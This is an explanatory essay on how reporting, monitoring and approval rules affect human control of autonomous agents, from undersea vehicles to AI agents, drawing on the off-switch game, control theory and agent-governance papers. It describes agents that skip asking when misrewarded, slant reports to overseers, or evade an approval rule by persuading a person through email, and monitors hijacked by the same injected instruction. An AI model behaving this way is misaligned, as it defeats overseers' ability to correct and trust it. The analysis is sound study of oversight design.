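# Reporting and monitoring requirements for autonomous agents and their effect on controllability

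## What reporting, monitoring and controllability mean

An autonomous agent is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal without a person directing each step. Space probes, drones, driverless taxis and AI programs that work through a task on a computer fit this description to varying degrees. Someone is still responsible for each agent. Reporting and monitoring requirements are the rules that set how much the agent must report, when it must wait for permission, and how people would notice trouble and step in. Following these rules takes time and attention, and they affect both how well the agent does its work and how easily people can correct it.

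Engineers faced this problem decades ago with undersea vehicles. Verplank's *Display Aids for Remote Control of Untethered Undersea Vehicles* dealt with submersibles that had no crew and no cable, so an operator on the surface had to steer using only sonar or slow-scan video (still pictures that arrive one at a time). His simulations suggested that steering by hand in such conditions was practically impossible without a display that predicted the vehicle's movements.

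Suppose a vehicle of this kind is on the seabed with instructions to remove a nut that has rusted onto its bolt. The arm can pull harder, which will free the nut but will probably break the bolt. A broken bolt does no harm if the pipe behind it is out of use, but it is a disaster if the pipe still holds pressure. The crew on the ship has drawings that show which is the case, and the vehicle does not. It can either pull harder or send the crew a question through the water and wait for the answer while its battery runs down.

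In this scene, the vehicle is the *agent* and the crew is the *overseer*, the person or organisation responsible for the agent and entitled to correct or stop it. A *report* is a message the agent sends to the overseer about its state, plans, actions or mistakes. *Monitoring* is observation that does not depend on the agent choosing to report, such as the ship's sonar track of the hull or an automatic log of the forces in the arm. If an AI agent runs on a language model, monitoring can include reading the *chain of thought*, the reasoning the model writes before it answers or acts.

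The vehicle works under an *approval requirement* if the crew has ruled that the arm may not pull beyond a certain force without their consent. *Deferral* means that the vehicle leaves the decision to the crew instead of acting alone. The *cost of asking* includes the battery charge, time, crew attention and bandwidth used, as well as any penalty the designers impose on the agent for consulting someone. The crew's *private information* is what they know about the pipe, and the vehicle's is what the arm's sensors register about the nut. Under *reporting by exception*, the crew tells the vehicle to stay silent unless the force passes a stated limit. A *lost link* is a signal failure that leaves the crew unable to observe or command the vehicle.

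*Controllability* is the degree to which the overseer can notice what the agent does and change or stop it in time to affect the outcome. Timing matters because a crew that receives a perfect account of the broken bolt an hour after the accident can no longer prevent it.

### Reporting, observing, approving and stopping

People often use "human oversight" as a single term for at least four things: the agent reports, the overseer observes, the overseer approves, and the overseer can stop the agent. Any of these can exist without the others, and small changes to the undersea vehicle's equipment would give an example of each.

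Reporting, monitoring, approval and the ability to stop a vehicle can each exist without the other three. If an underwater vehicle has a transmitter but no receiver and works out of range of the ship's sonar, it can report, but the crew cannot check, approve or stop anything it does. If it has neither a transmitter nor a receiver but stays within sonar range, the crew can watch it drift towards a wreck, but it cannot report to them and they cannot turn it. If it waits at a set depth, silent and out of sight, until the ship sends a "go" signal, and its receiver then shuts off, the crew has approved the dive but has no further part in it. If it runs on a power cable that carries no data, the crew can cut the current at any time but cannot tell whether it is a good moment to do so.

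An everyday case combines two of the four. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, describe an elevator operator who sees a passenger about to step in and presses the "door open" button, which reverses the automatic closing. The door mechanism doesn't send a report or wait for approval. For an elevator door, it is enough that the operator can see the passenger and stop the door from closing.

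The four also work at different times. Approval comes before the action and a stop comes during it, while a report may come before, during or after. A report made after a bolt breaks can help with repairing it or handling the next one, but it cannot prevent the break. So a rule that makes an agent report more may leave the overseer's power to stop it unchanged, and anyone who defends the rule as a means of control has to show how the extra reporting improves control.

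### Supervisory control and the ten levels

Engineers call the crew's position *supervisory control*, by analogy with a manager who gives staff general directions and gets back summaries. In Sheridan and Hennessy's strict sense of the term, one or more people set the starting conditions for a computer, adjust it now and then and receive information from it, while the computer itself "closes a control loop", meaning that it senses the result of its own action and corrects the next one. The arm senses the nut's resistance and turns further without anyone on the ship being involved. A slow link therefore does less damage under supervisory control than under manual steering, because the fast corrections happen on the seabed and only the instructions have to travel over the link.

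Sheridan and Hennessy describe the supervisor's work as a cycle of five steps: plan the task, instruct the computer, monitor the execution and make small adjustments, intervene when necessary, and learn from the experience to plan better. Reports can inform several of these steps. But a person cannot be aware of everything happening in a complex system at once, so they wanted the machine to give the supervisor all the information a particular decision requires and no more. This suggests that human attention limits what reporting can achieve.

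*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a technical report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set out a ten-level scale of how much decision-making passes from a person to a computer. Engineers still cite it. A teleoperator is a machine with sensors and often an arm that a person controls from a distance. The table paraphrases the ten levels as listed by GSAW (2020), a workshop on ground systems for spacecraft.

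| Level | Division of work between human and computer |
|---|---|
| 1 | The human does the whole task. |
| 2 | The computer offers options. |
| 3 | The computer offers options and recommends one. |
| 4 | The computer picks an action, and the human decides whether to carry it out. |
| 5 | The computer picks an action and carries it out once the human approves. |
| 6 | The computer acts unless the human vetoes within a set time. |
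| 7 | The computer acts, then informs the human. |
| 8 | The computer acts, and informs the human if asked. |
| 9 | The computer acts, and decides what to tell the human. |
| 10 | The computer acts, and decides what to tell the human and whether to tell anything at all. |

Up to level 6, the levels differ in who decides. From level 7 on, the computer always decides and acts by itself, and the levels differ only in whether it must inform the human, informs the human on request, or chooses whether to inform. A level 7 vehicle on the seabed breaks the bolt and reports it to the crew. At level 8, the crew learns about the bolt only if someone asks, and they would need to suspect that something had happened before asking. At level 10, silence could mean that nothing happened or that the vehicle decided the broken bolt was not worth reporting.

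This discretion differs from reporting by exception, in which the overseer sets the reporting condition in advance. Silence then means that the condition has not been met, as long as the agent and the link both work. At level 10 the agent sets the condition, and the overseer may not know what it is.

Later versions of the scale describe the top differently, so a level cited only by number can be misread. In the table in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which follows a version from 2000, the second-highest level is a computer that informs the human only if it decides to, and the highest is one that acts autonomously and ignores the human. In *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis*, the highest level is again a computer that carries out the task and decides whether to tell the human.

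The scale also omits monitoring, and it explicitly includes the power to stop the machine only in the timed veto of level 6. A level 10 machine with a complete automatic log and a reliable off switch could well be easier to control than a level 7 machine that reports its irreversible acts. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* makes the broader criticism that a single scale ties more automation to less human control, although a designer can aim for high levels of both.

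Sheridan claimed less for the scale than some of its users have. In his later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, he explains that he and Verplank meant to counter the popular notion that a system was either automated or not, and that they never intended the scale as design guidance. Canellas and Haga (2020) cite a similar statement he made in 2018, in which he gave the American road-safety regulator's categories for automated vehicles as an example of levels that do not suit their context. The scale is best read as a vocabulary for describing automation, and the crew cannot use it to decide which level is right for the rusted nut.

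### What asking is worth

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a very simple model of what an agent gains by asking a human before it acts. A robot considering a single action can take it immediately, bypassing the human, switch itself off, or propose the action to the human and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

U is the value of the action to the human, and being switched off has a value of zero. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. They still have the same goal, so both receive the same payoff.

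Start with a robot that does not ask. The best it can do is act if the average value of the action is positive and stay idle otherwise. With E[ ] for the expected value, the probability-weighted average, this earns

max(E[U], 0).

If the robot asks, a rational human lets through the good actions and blocks the bad ones. The robot collects U whenever U is positive and zero whenever it is negative, which on average comes to

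E[max(U, 0)].

The difference is the value of asking:

V = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

V is never negative, because a human who blocks only bad actions cannot make the average worse. It is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this exactly parallels a standard result in decision theory, that free information never has negative expected value to someone who uses it well. The human's yes or no is information about the sign of U.

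The vehicle on the seabed might assign a probability of 0.9 to the pipe being dead, in which case pulling harder is worth +10, and 0.1 to the pipe being live, in which case it is worth −20. Acting alone then yields 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 on average. Asking the crew first yields 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, which is 2 more, because the crew will block the pull if the pipe is live.

That 2 is the expected harm avoided, a one-in-ten chance of losing 20. A one-in-a-hundred chance of losing 200 also makes asking worth 2, so a much rarer but much worse accident can justify the same question.

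The original game has no penalty for asking, but on the seabed there is one, which we can model by subtracting a penalty c from the payoff whenever the agent asks. The agent then asks only if V is greater than c. With a penalty of 1, asking yields 8 and acting alone yields 7, so the vehicle asks. With a penalty of 3, asking yields only 6, so the vehicle pulls without asking, though it is just as loyal as before. This departs from the original result, in which a robot with a rational human never has a reason to avoid the off switch. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) note that the main results require human feedback to carry no penalty, and credit the proof to Freedman and Gleave (2022).

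The value of asking depends heavily on how sure the agent is. With the stakes held at +10 and −20, it moves like this:

| Chance that the action is good | Best choice without asking | Its expected value | Expected value if asking is free | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | act | 9.7 | 9.9 | 0.2 |
| 0.90 | act | 7 | 9 | 2 |
| 0.67 (two thirds) | either | 0 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 0.50 | stay idle | 0 | 5 | 5 |
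| 0.20 | stay idle | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Asking is most valuable when the agent is unsure whether to act or stay idle, and becomes less valuable as the agent grows more confident in either choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same pattern with a bell-shaped distribution over U. In the lower rows, the agent does nothing when the cost of asking exceeds its value, so a high cost can make an agent either rash or too timid to be useful. The value the agent assigns to asking depends on its own confidence, which may be misplaced. A vehicle that is wrongly 99% certain the pipe is dead will put the value of asking at 0.2 and pull, even when the cost of asking is 1.

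The result depends on strong assumptions, and shared goals may be the strongest. Suppose the designers had rewarded the vehicle with 10 for every nut it frees, whatever happens to the pipe. It would then get 10 by acting alone but an average of only 9 by asking, because the crew would say no one time in ten. The vehicle would therefore never ask, even if asking carried no penalty.

The overseer must also be rational, in the sense of approving good actions and blocking bad ones. If the crew gives the wrong answer one time in ten, whichever answer is right, asking yields 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.1 × 20 = 7.9. Asking is then worth 0.9 instead of 2, so a penalty of 1 for asking is already too much. If the crew errs more than about 18% of the time, the vehicle does better to pull than to ask, even when asking carries no penalty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the extreme example of an autonomous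 car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where nobody should show the toddler an off switch. In their own calculations, the human errs mostly when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any pattern of beliefs and errors.

Finally, the overseer must be informed. The crew can judge the pull's value only if they have all the vehicle's information about it, and the arm may detect a crack in the bolt that isn't in any drawing. Garber and colleagues built a version of the game in which each side has private information. In that version, even an agent that shares the goals of a perfectly rational human sometimes does best by not asking.

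## The case for frequent reports and prior approval

In the off-switch models, the agent decides whether to ask. That is a weakness if the agent's judgement is faulty, as with the overconfident vehicle on the seabed. People who favour frequent reports and prior approval want the overseer to decide instead, setting in advance how often the agent must report and which actions need consent. The agent must comply however confident it is.

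Supporters of frequent reports and prior approval argue that people cannot correct errors they cannot see, and that errors compound between observations. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper OpenAI published when GPT-4 was its current model, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues point out that an agent often needs to take a long sequence of correct actions, so even if failure is rare at each step, the whole task can be likely to fail.

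An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 100-step task without a mistake only 37% of the time. If someone checks the work only at the end, and the agent starts again after every failure, completing the task correctly takes about 273 steps on average. If someone checks after every ten steps and the agent repeats only the faulty ten, the average falls to about 111. These figures assume that checks take no time or effort and catch every mistake, and that the agent can undo a faulty step.

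*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a trial in which Anthropic had its AI model Claude run a small vending machine in its office. Claude found suppliers and adjusted the stock to what employees wanted, but it also kept selling novelty metal cubes below cost and giving discounts to anyone who pressed for them. By the end of the month the machine had lost money, though no single sale would have alarmed anybody. Anthropic repeated the trial with newer models and better oversight tools, including a second AI agent as "CEO", and the results in its offices improved substantially. The same system then lost over $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal. Because Anthropic changed the models and the oversight together, the improvement is only weak evidence for closer oversight.

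### How much reporting an unstable system needs

Control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with keeping a system close to a desired state, has an exact version of the argument. Let x(k) be the error at step k, for example the number of metres between the undersea vehicle and the spot where it should hover. The error develops as

x(k+1) = a·x(k) + u(k) + noise,

where u(k) is the correction the crew sends and the noise is a random push from the current. If a is larger than 1, the system is *unstable*, meaning that an uncorrected error grows by the factor a at every step. With a = 2 it doubles, and with a = 1.1 it grows by a tenth.

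The crew cannot see x and has to rely on reports. Say they know that the vehicle is somewhere within a stretch 8 metres long. With a = 2, the distance between any two possible positions doubles, so one step later the stretch is 16 metres long. A correction moves the whole stretch but doesn't shorten it. Only a report can do that. A single bit, "left half" or "right half", cuts it back to 8 metres, which would just break even if there were no noise. In general, a report of R bits can distinguish 2^R pieces, so the length changes by a factor of a/2^R per step. It shrinks only if

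R > log₂|a|.

This is the *data-rate theorem*. In *Data Rate Theorem for Stabilization Over Time-Varying Feedback Channels*, Minero, Franceschetti and colleagues (2009) trace it through an influential paper by Tatikonda and Mitter, who assumed that the random pushes never exceed some limit, and work by Nair and Evans, who dropped that assumption. *Control Capacity* (2017) gives another illustration of the theorem, with the error written as a binary number. Each doubling moves every digit up one place, so a digit that was too small to matter rises above the noise, and the controller has to learn that digit to cancel it.

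For a = 2 the crew needs more than 1 bit per step. For a = 1.1 it needs only about 0.14 bits per step, or roughly one yes-or-no answer every seven steps. An error growing by a tenth each step also takes about seven steps to double. For any a above 1, the overseer needs slightly more than one bit in the time the error takes to double. If a is below 1, errors die out and the system stays stable without reports.

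More reporting helps much less once the rate is above the threshold. *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (Kostina, Peres and colleagues, 2018) shows that if a sender must choose one of M messages at every step, the smallest M that can stabilize the system is the first whole number above a, which is two for a = 1.1 and three for a = 2. If no push is larger than B, M messages eventually keep the error within B/(1 − a/M). For a = 1.1, this limit is about 2.2B with two messages. For a = 2, it is 3B with three messages, 2B with four and 1.14B with sixteen. No amount of reporting gets the limit below B, because the latest push always comes before the report about it.

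If the pushes have no known limit, a freak current can carry the vehicle outside the stretch where the crew believes it to be, and "left half" then means nothing. Kostina and colleagues solve this by setting aside an occasional bit to confirm that the error is still within the assumed range. If it isn't, the controller stops correcting and searches larger and larger ranges until it finds the vehicle. Some of an agent's reports should likewise test whether the overseer's general picture is right, because routine progress messages are useful only while it is.

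### When reports go missing

Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues (2004), in *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, studied reports that are detailed but don't always arrive. The Kalman filter is the standard method for combining noisy measurements with a model of how a system moves, to get the best estimate of where it is. In their version each measurement arrives with probability p, independently of the others. For a system with a single error, the expected squared error of the estimate stays bounded only if

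p > 1 − 1/a².

The threshold exists because longer runs of missing reports are less likely but increase the error more. Each missing report multiplies the squared error by a², so a run of n missing reports, which has probability (1 − p)ⁿ, multiplies it by a²ⁿ. The average therefore contains terms of the form ((1 − p)a²)ⁿ, and their sum is finite only if (1 − p)a² is below 1, which means p must be above 1 − 1/a². For a = 2, more than 75% of reports must arrive, and for a = 1.1, more than about 17%. Sinopoli and colleagues also simulated a system with a = −1.25, which has a threshold of 36%. The error grew dramatically when 30% of reports arrived but not when 40% did.

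| Growth factor a | Steps for an error to double | Bits needed per step (more than) | Share of reports that must arrive (more than) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 7.3 | 0.14 | 17% |
| 1.25 | 3.1 | 0.32 | 36% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 75% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 94% |

The last two columns describe separate ideal cases, one in which every report arrives and one in which each report can be as detailed as the sender likes. Minero and colleagues combined the two cases. If a = 2 and 80% of reports arrive, their condition requires more than 2 bits per report, twice what a perfect link would need. More detail can make up for some lost reports, but if 75% or fewer arrive, no amount of detail is enough.

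The threshold also depends on what the overseer wants to avoid, as *Geometric remarks on Kalman filtering with intermittent observations* (2009) points out. If the crew cares about the average size of the error and not its square, the same sum gives a threshold of 1 − 1/a, which is 50% for a = 2. With 60% of reports arriving, the average error would stay bounded while the average squared error would grow without limit, because long silences are rare but end in enormous errors. An overseer who worries mainly about rare disasters needs the stricter threshold for squared error.

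A report that arrives too late for anyone to act on it is no better than a missing one. Sinopoli and colleagues write that in control theory, "significant delay is equivalent to loss".

### Where the analogy fails

Applied to agents, this theory implies that how often an agent needs to report depends on how fast things go wrong. An agent that sorts old photographs into folders could probably work all afternoon unobserved, while one that moves money between accounts may need a check every few seconds, even if it makes fewer mistakes.

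The theorem's numbers can't be applied to autonomous agents. An engineer can measure the growth factor *a* for a hovering vehicle, but nobody knows the growth factor of a mistake in a software project, and it may change partway through. The theorem's bit requirement also covers only information about the error, so an agent could send pages of text without meeting it if they leave out the fact the overseer needs.

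The sender in the theorem has no goals of its own and encodes messages only to inform the controller. Minero and colleagues call it a crucial assumption that sender and receiver can agree on their starting point in advance. An agent whose goals differ from the overseer's may have a reason to slant its reports. The theorem's controller also decodes each message instantly and without fatigue, unlike a human overseer.

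Most importantly for this view, the mathematics assumes that the controller can always make up for an error later, because u can be as large as necessary. It therefore supports frequent reports but doesn't directly support prior approval. The case for approval has to rest on actions that nobody can undo, such as breaking a bolt.

### Approval for what nobody can undo

Shavit and colleagues describe a user outside Japan who tells an AI assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. A prompt and honest report of the purchase might not have helped, but a rule that purchases need consent would have.

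They recommend that users authorise such actions in advance, and give a large irreversible financial transaction as the typical case. For lesser actions, they propose a ledger of everything the agent has done, which the user can read afterwards. The ledger covers far more actions and barely slows the agent, but it suits only actions that are fairly easy to reverse, so they advise keeping approval for the rest. This selective approach is stronger than requiring approval for everything, because a user who has to approve many decisions must make each one quickly and may start approving them without scrutiny. Approval also means little if the user doesn't know enough to judge the request.

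Because errors can compound, under some proposals the company running an agent could make it "time out" at intervals until a person has reviewed its work and authorised it to continue. This limits how far a mistake can grow unobserved, even if no single action was important enough to need approval.

They also want the agent's activity to be *legible*, so that the user can follow its actions and the reasoning behind them. Agents built on language models can conveniently do this with a chain of thought. They warn, though, that models sometimes don't rely on the reasoning they write down, and that this reasoning can run to thousands of words for a single action. A second AI system could read it instead of the user, but if it uses the same model as the agent, the running cost may double, and a malicious instruction that hijacks the agent may also hijack the monitor.

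An agent can get around an approval rule by acting through other people. Shavit and colleagues describe an agent that is not allowed to take some action itself but can send email, so it persuades a person to do it. To prevent this, the overseer has to monitor the agent's communications as well as its requests for permission. This is one reason people who favour prior approval usually favour monitoring too.

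### Identifiers, real-time monitoring and logs

A user who approves an agent's purchases still cannot see what thousands of agents are doing to a market. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue for oversight on that larger scale. They define visibility as information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used. Without a person in the loop, they argue, an agent may take several consequential actions in quick succession before anyone notices. Other harms develop slowly. They imagine an agent that screens and interviews job applicants, decides whom to hire and later analyses how the recruits perform. A bias in such an agent could become entrenched for years, and might show up only when someone compares many companies.

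One of the three kinds of measure they assess is the *agent identifier*, a mark on an agent's output that shows an AI agent is involved, and possibly which one. It might be a watermark on an image or a line of data in a request to a bank. An "agent card" attached to the identifier could state who the user and developer are, what the agent is allowed to do, and how it performed in tests. If people complain of a scam, a regulator can trace the transactions to an agent and ask the company running it to investigate it or shut it down.

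*Real-time monitoring* is automated analysis of an agent's behaviour while it acts. It can stop a forbidden action, or pause a large transaction until the user confirms it, much as a bank suspends an account when it suspects fraud. It can also combine information from many agents to find patterns that are dangerous only at scale, such as prices that move together because the agents are colluding. But it catches only problems that can be recognised immediately, so it works best for clear rules.

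*Activity logs* record an agent's inputs and outputs for later study. Investigators can use them to find the cause of an accident, and researchers can use them to detect slow harms such as biased hiring. To detect slow harms, companies may have to keep logs long after the agent has stopped running.

All three measures are mainly forms of monitoring, since the company that runs an agent can see its inputs and outputs. This partly avoids the problem of an agent slanting its reports, but it doesn't help with agents that people download and run on their own machines. For those, Chan and colleagues suggest relying on the firms that rent out computing power and on the services agents need. A bank, for example, might refuse any agent without a trusted identifier. They concede that an agent could get around this by using the bank's website as a person would.

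Both papers are early and tentative. Chan and colleagues say they do not advocate immediate implementation, and Shavit and colleagues list open questions for every practice. In 2024, Chan and colleagues wrote that agents sometimes struggled with simple tasks. By 2026, according to Gardhouse and colleagues, agents had entered the mainstream and companies were using them widely to produce software and conduct business.

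### What European law requires, and when

The European Union's AI Act makes parts of this programme legally binding for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to log events automatically over their lifetime. Article 14 requires them to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, which includes understanding their limits, overriding their output and interrupting them with a stop button or similar means. The Act requires the ability to stop a system as well as observe it, so a provider cannot satisfy Article 14 with good logs alone.

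Neither duty applies yet. Both were due to start on 2 August 2026, but six days earlier an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus came into force and postponed them, as Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports. The high-risk requirements now start on 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed areas such as recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and lifts. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the official reasons for the delay, which were that the technical standards and the national authorities were both behind schedule. The rules generally apply to a system already on the market before its date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though systems meant for public authorities have separate terms.

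Many agents may never come under these two articles. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but most of its substantive obligations apply only to high-risk systems, and acting alone doesn't make an agent high-risk. The hiring agent that Chan and colleagues imagined would be covered from December 2027, because recruitment is on the Act's high-risk list, but the assistant with the plane ticket probably would not be. Gardhouse and colleagues also judge the Act's approach to oversight ill-suited to systems whose purpose is to work largely without people.

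One small part of the identifier proposal is already law. According to Legal 500, the Act has required since 2 August 2026 that people be told when they are interacting with an AI system and that AI-generated content carry a machine-readable mark, though generators already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add the mark. These disclosures show that an AI is involved, but they don't identify the particular agent or the person answerable for it, which an investigator would need to know.

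### The objection from privacy and power

Chan and colleagues raise a privacy objection to their own proposals. If agents take over people's shopping, correspondence and banking, logs of what the agents do may reveal much about their users' lives, and this information is easier to collect because it all passes through the company that runs the agent. Governments or companies could abuse it. A handful of firms dominate the market for rented computing power, so monitoring their customers would come close to monitoring much of society. If banks and other services accept only certified agents, users may have to choose among a few large providers, even if those providers are intrusive. Shavit and colleagues add that people may censor themselves if they know someone is monitoring their agent.

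Chan and colleagues' best answer is that real-time monitoring doesn't require storing anything. A filter can delete an abusive text message without keeping a copy of the conversation, and some cloud companies already offered business customers language models with no lasting logs, subject to checks for abuse. Where logs do exist, the holder can limit who sees them and in how much detail. A researcher might get only statistics, while an investigator who wants a named person's records would have to show a compelling need to an independent adjudicator. Financial regulation offers a precedent for matching the intrusion to the risk, since the American futures regulator collects identifying information on traders above a certain size. Chan and colleagues suggest countering concentration with voluntary standards and free, open-source identifiers, so that a user could add one without going through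 a large company.

These answers protect privacy by giving up some of the benefit. Monitoring without storage catches the forbidden payment but misses the biased hiring agent, because nobody can recognise the bias on the day it happens. Limits on access leave the records in place, and a government or a thief may ignore the limits. The privacy objection is therefore strongest against long-term, detailed logs of ordinary people's agents, and much weaker against logs of a company's hiring system or trading desk. It barely applies to prior approval by the user, who learns only what their own agent is about to do.

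## The case for independence within limits set in advance

Prior approval works best when the approver knows at least as much about the decision as the agent does, but often the agent knows more. For example, a vehicle turning a nut on the seabed can detect whether the nut is starting to move, which the crew on the ship cannot do. The vehicle's description may be out of date by the time the crew's instruction comes back. An overseer who keeps stepping in may also leave the agent with little reason to look for good solutions. People concerned about these problems want the overseer to set goals and limits before the agent starts, let it choose its own actions within them, and judge the results afterwards.

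Armies call a similar practice mission command. A commander tells subordinates what to achieve, why it matters and what they must not do, and leaves the method to them. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) finds the same pattern in Peter Drucker's writing on management, where the ideal manager sets goals and constraints beforehand and doesn't intervene while the subordinate works.

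An agent under this arrangement can report as often as its link allows, but it acts without waiting for an answer.

### Why reports from a biased agent lose information

An overseer who knows less than the agent could ask it for the facts and then decide. Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) compares this with delegating the decision to the agent, and finds that the overseer does better to delegate as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the overseer's uncertainty. The comparison builds on Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), which models messages that the sender can send without penalty and the receiver cannot verify.

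Suppose the right force for the undersea vehicle's arm is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, where 1 is the arm's maximum. The vehicle can sense the right force, but the crew can learn it only from the vehicle. The crew's loss is the square of the difference between the force used and the right force. The designers rewarded the vehicle a little too much for freeing nuts, so it always prefers a force that is too high by b, its *bias*.

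If the vehicle decides, it overshoots by b every time and the crew loses b². With b = 0.1, that is 0.01.

If the crew decides, it can't believe any exact figure the vehicle reports, because the vehicle always gains by inflating it. Suppose the right force is 0.5 but the vehicle's objective favors 0.6. If the crew took reports at face value, the vehicle would report 0.6. If the crew understood this and subtracted 0.1 from every report, the vehicle would do best to report 0.7.

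A vaguer report can still be honest. With b = 0.1, the vehicle can credibly send two messages, "low" for a right force below 0.3 and "high" for anything above. The crew answers each with the middle of its range, 0.15 or 0.65. When the right force is 0.3, the vehicle's preferred force is 0.4, halfway between the two answers, so it is indifferent between them. It prefers 0.15 when the right force is lower and 0.65 when it is higher, so it gains nothing by lying. But the crew learns only which of the two ranges the force lies in, and its average loss is about 0.031, three times the loss from letting the vehicle decide.

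For other values of b, the same reasoning divides the scale into ranges, each 4b longer than the one below it. N such ranges fit on the scale only if

2N(N − 1)b < 1.

With the largest N that fits, the crew's average loss is

1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

The first term is the loss the crew would have if the N ranges were equally long, and the second is the extra loss because they are not. Whenever the vehicle can send at least two different messages, the second term alone is at least b². In this example, then, the crew should let the vehicle decide whenever its reports carry any information.

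Once b reaches 0.25, only one range fits, so the crew learns nothing from the reports. Its best choice is then to use a force of 0.5 every time, for an average loss of about 0.083. With b = 0.3, letting the vehicle decide gives a loss of 0.090, so the crew does slightly better by keeping control, even without useful reports.

The result depends on the crew being unable to verify the messages. If a trustworthy log of the arm's sensor readings reached the ship in time, the crew would know the right force and could apply it with no loss. So this argument for independence is weakest where monitoring is reliable and fast.

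### Limits, vetoes and shared control

The crew can do better than leaving the vehicle's force unrestricted by forbidding any force above 1 − b. While the right force is below 1 − 2b, the limit makes no difference. Above that point, the vehicle pulls at the limit, which is the middle of the remaining range and so the crew's own best guess. The average loss falls to b² − (4/3)b³.

| Bias b | Messages the vehicle can credibly send | Loss if the crew listens and decides | Loss if the vehicle decides freely | Loss if it decides below the best limit |
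|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 1 (no information) | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.4 | 1 (no information) | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.075 |

With b = 0.3, the crew does better by keeping control than by giving the vehicle full freedom, but it does best by letting the vehicle decide within a limit. For any bias below 0.5 in this example, a well-chosen limit works better than having the crew listen to the vehicle and then decide. But the crew has to know the bias to choose the limit well, and it may not know how far the reward has distorted the vehicle's preferences.

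Unlike a limit set in advance, a veto lets the overseer decide case by case after seeing what the agent proposes. Dessein found that keeping a veto typically makes the overseer worse off unless the conflict of interest with the agent is extreme. An agent that needs consent has a reason to propose whatever a poorly informed overseer will accept, so some of what it knows never affects the decision.

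The apparent contradiction with the off-switch game, where a human's power to say no could only help, arises because the human held the private information there and the agent holds it in Dessein's model. With the rusted nut, each side knows something the other doesn't, so the crew could sensibly decide before the dive which pipes are off limits and let the vehicle choose how much force to use on the others.

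Handing over part of the work can also improve the agent's reports about the rest. Alonso (2009) studied an overseer and an agent with two connected activities. If the activities are complementary, meaning that doing more of one makes the other more valuable, giving the agent control of one activity can improve its communication enough to make up for the control the overseer loses. If the activities are substitutes, sharing control makes communication worse, and the overseer should never share control.

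### Initiative and distrust

The discussion so far has assumed that the agent already knows the right answer. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) considers an agent that must first put effort into finding a good option. If the agent expects the overseer to overrule it, it gains less from finding a good option and so puts in less effort.

A simple version shows the effect. The overseer finds an option with probability E and, having found one, imposes it. The agent chooses the probability e of finding an option, at a cost of e²/2 in effort, and gains 1 if its own option goes ahead. That can happen only if the overseer has found nothing, so the agent's expected gain is

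(1 − E)e − e²/2,

which is largest when e = 1 − E. An overseer who never looks gets full effort, and one who finds an option half the time gets half effort. The chance that at least one of them finds something is E + (1 − E)², which is 100% if the overseer never looks, 75% at E = 0.5, and 100% again if the overseer always succeeds. With these numbers, half-hearted involvement is the worst choice, because it discourages the agent without replacing its work.

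People may also resent control itself. Falk and Kosfeld (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, tested this with a game in which one participant, the agent, chose how much to do for another, the principal. The principal could first impose a minimum or leave the choice open. Most agents did less when the principal imposed a minimum. When asked how the decision felt, most of those who reacted badly described it as a signal of distrust.

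Control didn't always leave the principal worse off. The effect depends on how strict the control is, and a weak rule can be worse than either a strict rule or none. Suppose half the agents would freely give 40 points and the other half nothing, for an average of 20. If a minimum of 10 annoys the generous half into giving exactly 10, the average drops to 10. A minimum of 30 would raise the average to at least 30, even if the generous half gave no more than required.

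Later experiments found effects of different sizes. Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2020) describe results from laboratories in several countries as mixed on whether the lost motivation outweighs the benefits of control. They suggest that a country's institutions may affect how people react, but note that systematic evidence was missing. The earlier experiment is good evidence that some people dislike control, but it only weakly supports the conclusion that employers in general should avoid it.

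This resentment need not carry over to machines. A spacecraft doesn't work less because its controllers distrust it. Aghion and Tirole's argument carries over only in part. A program doesn't get discouraged, but if its designers penalize it for using computing time during training and reward it only when its own proposals go ahead, it may learn not to search very hard when refusal is likely. Biased reports can lose information even if the agent has no human feelings, as long as it knows more than its overseer, has slightly different goals and chooses its messages to serve them.

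### Remote Agent takes over a spacecraft

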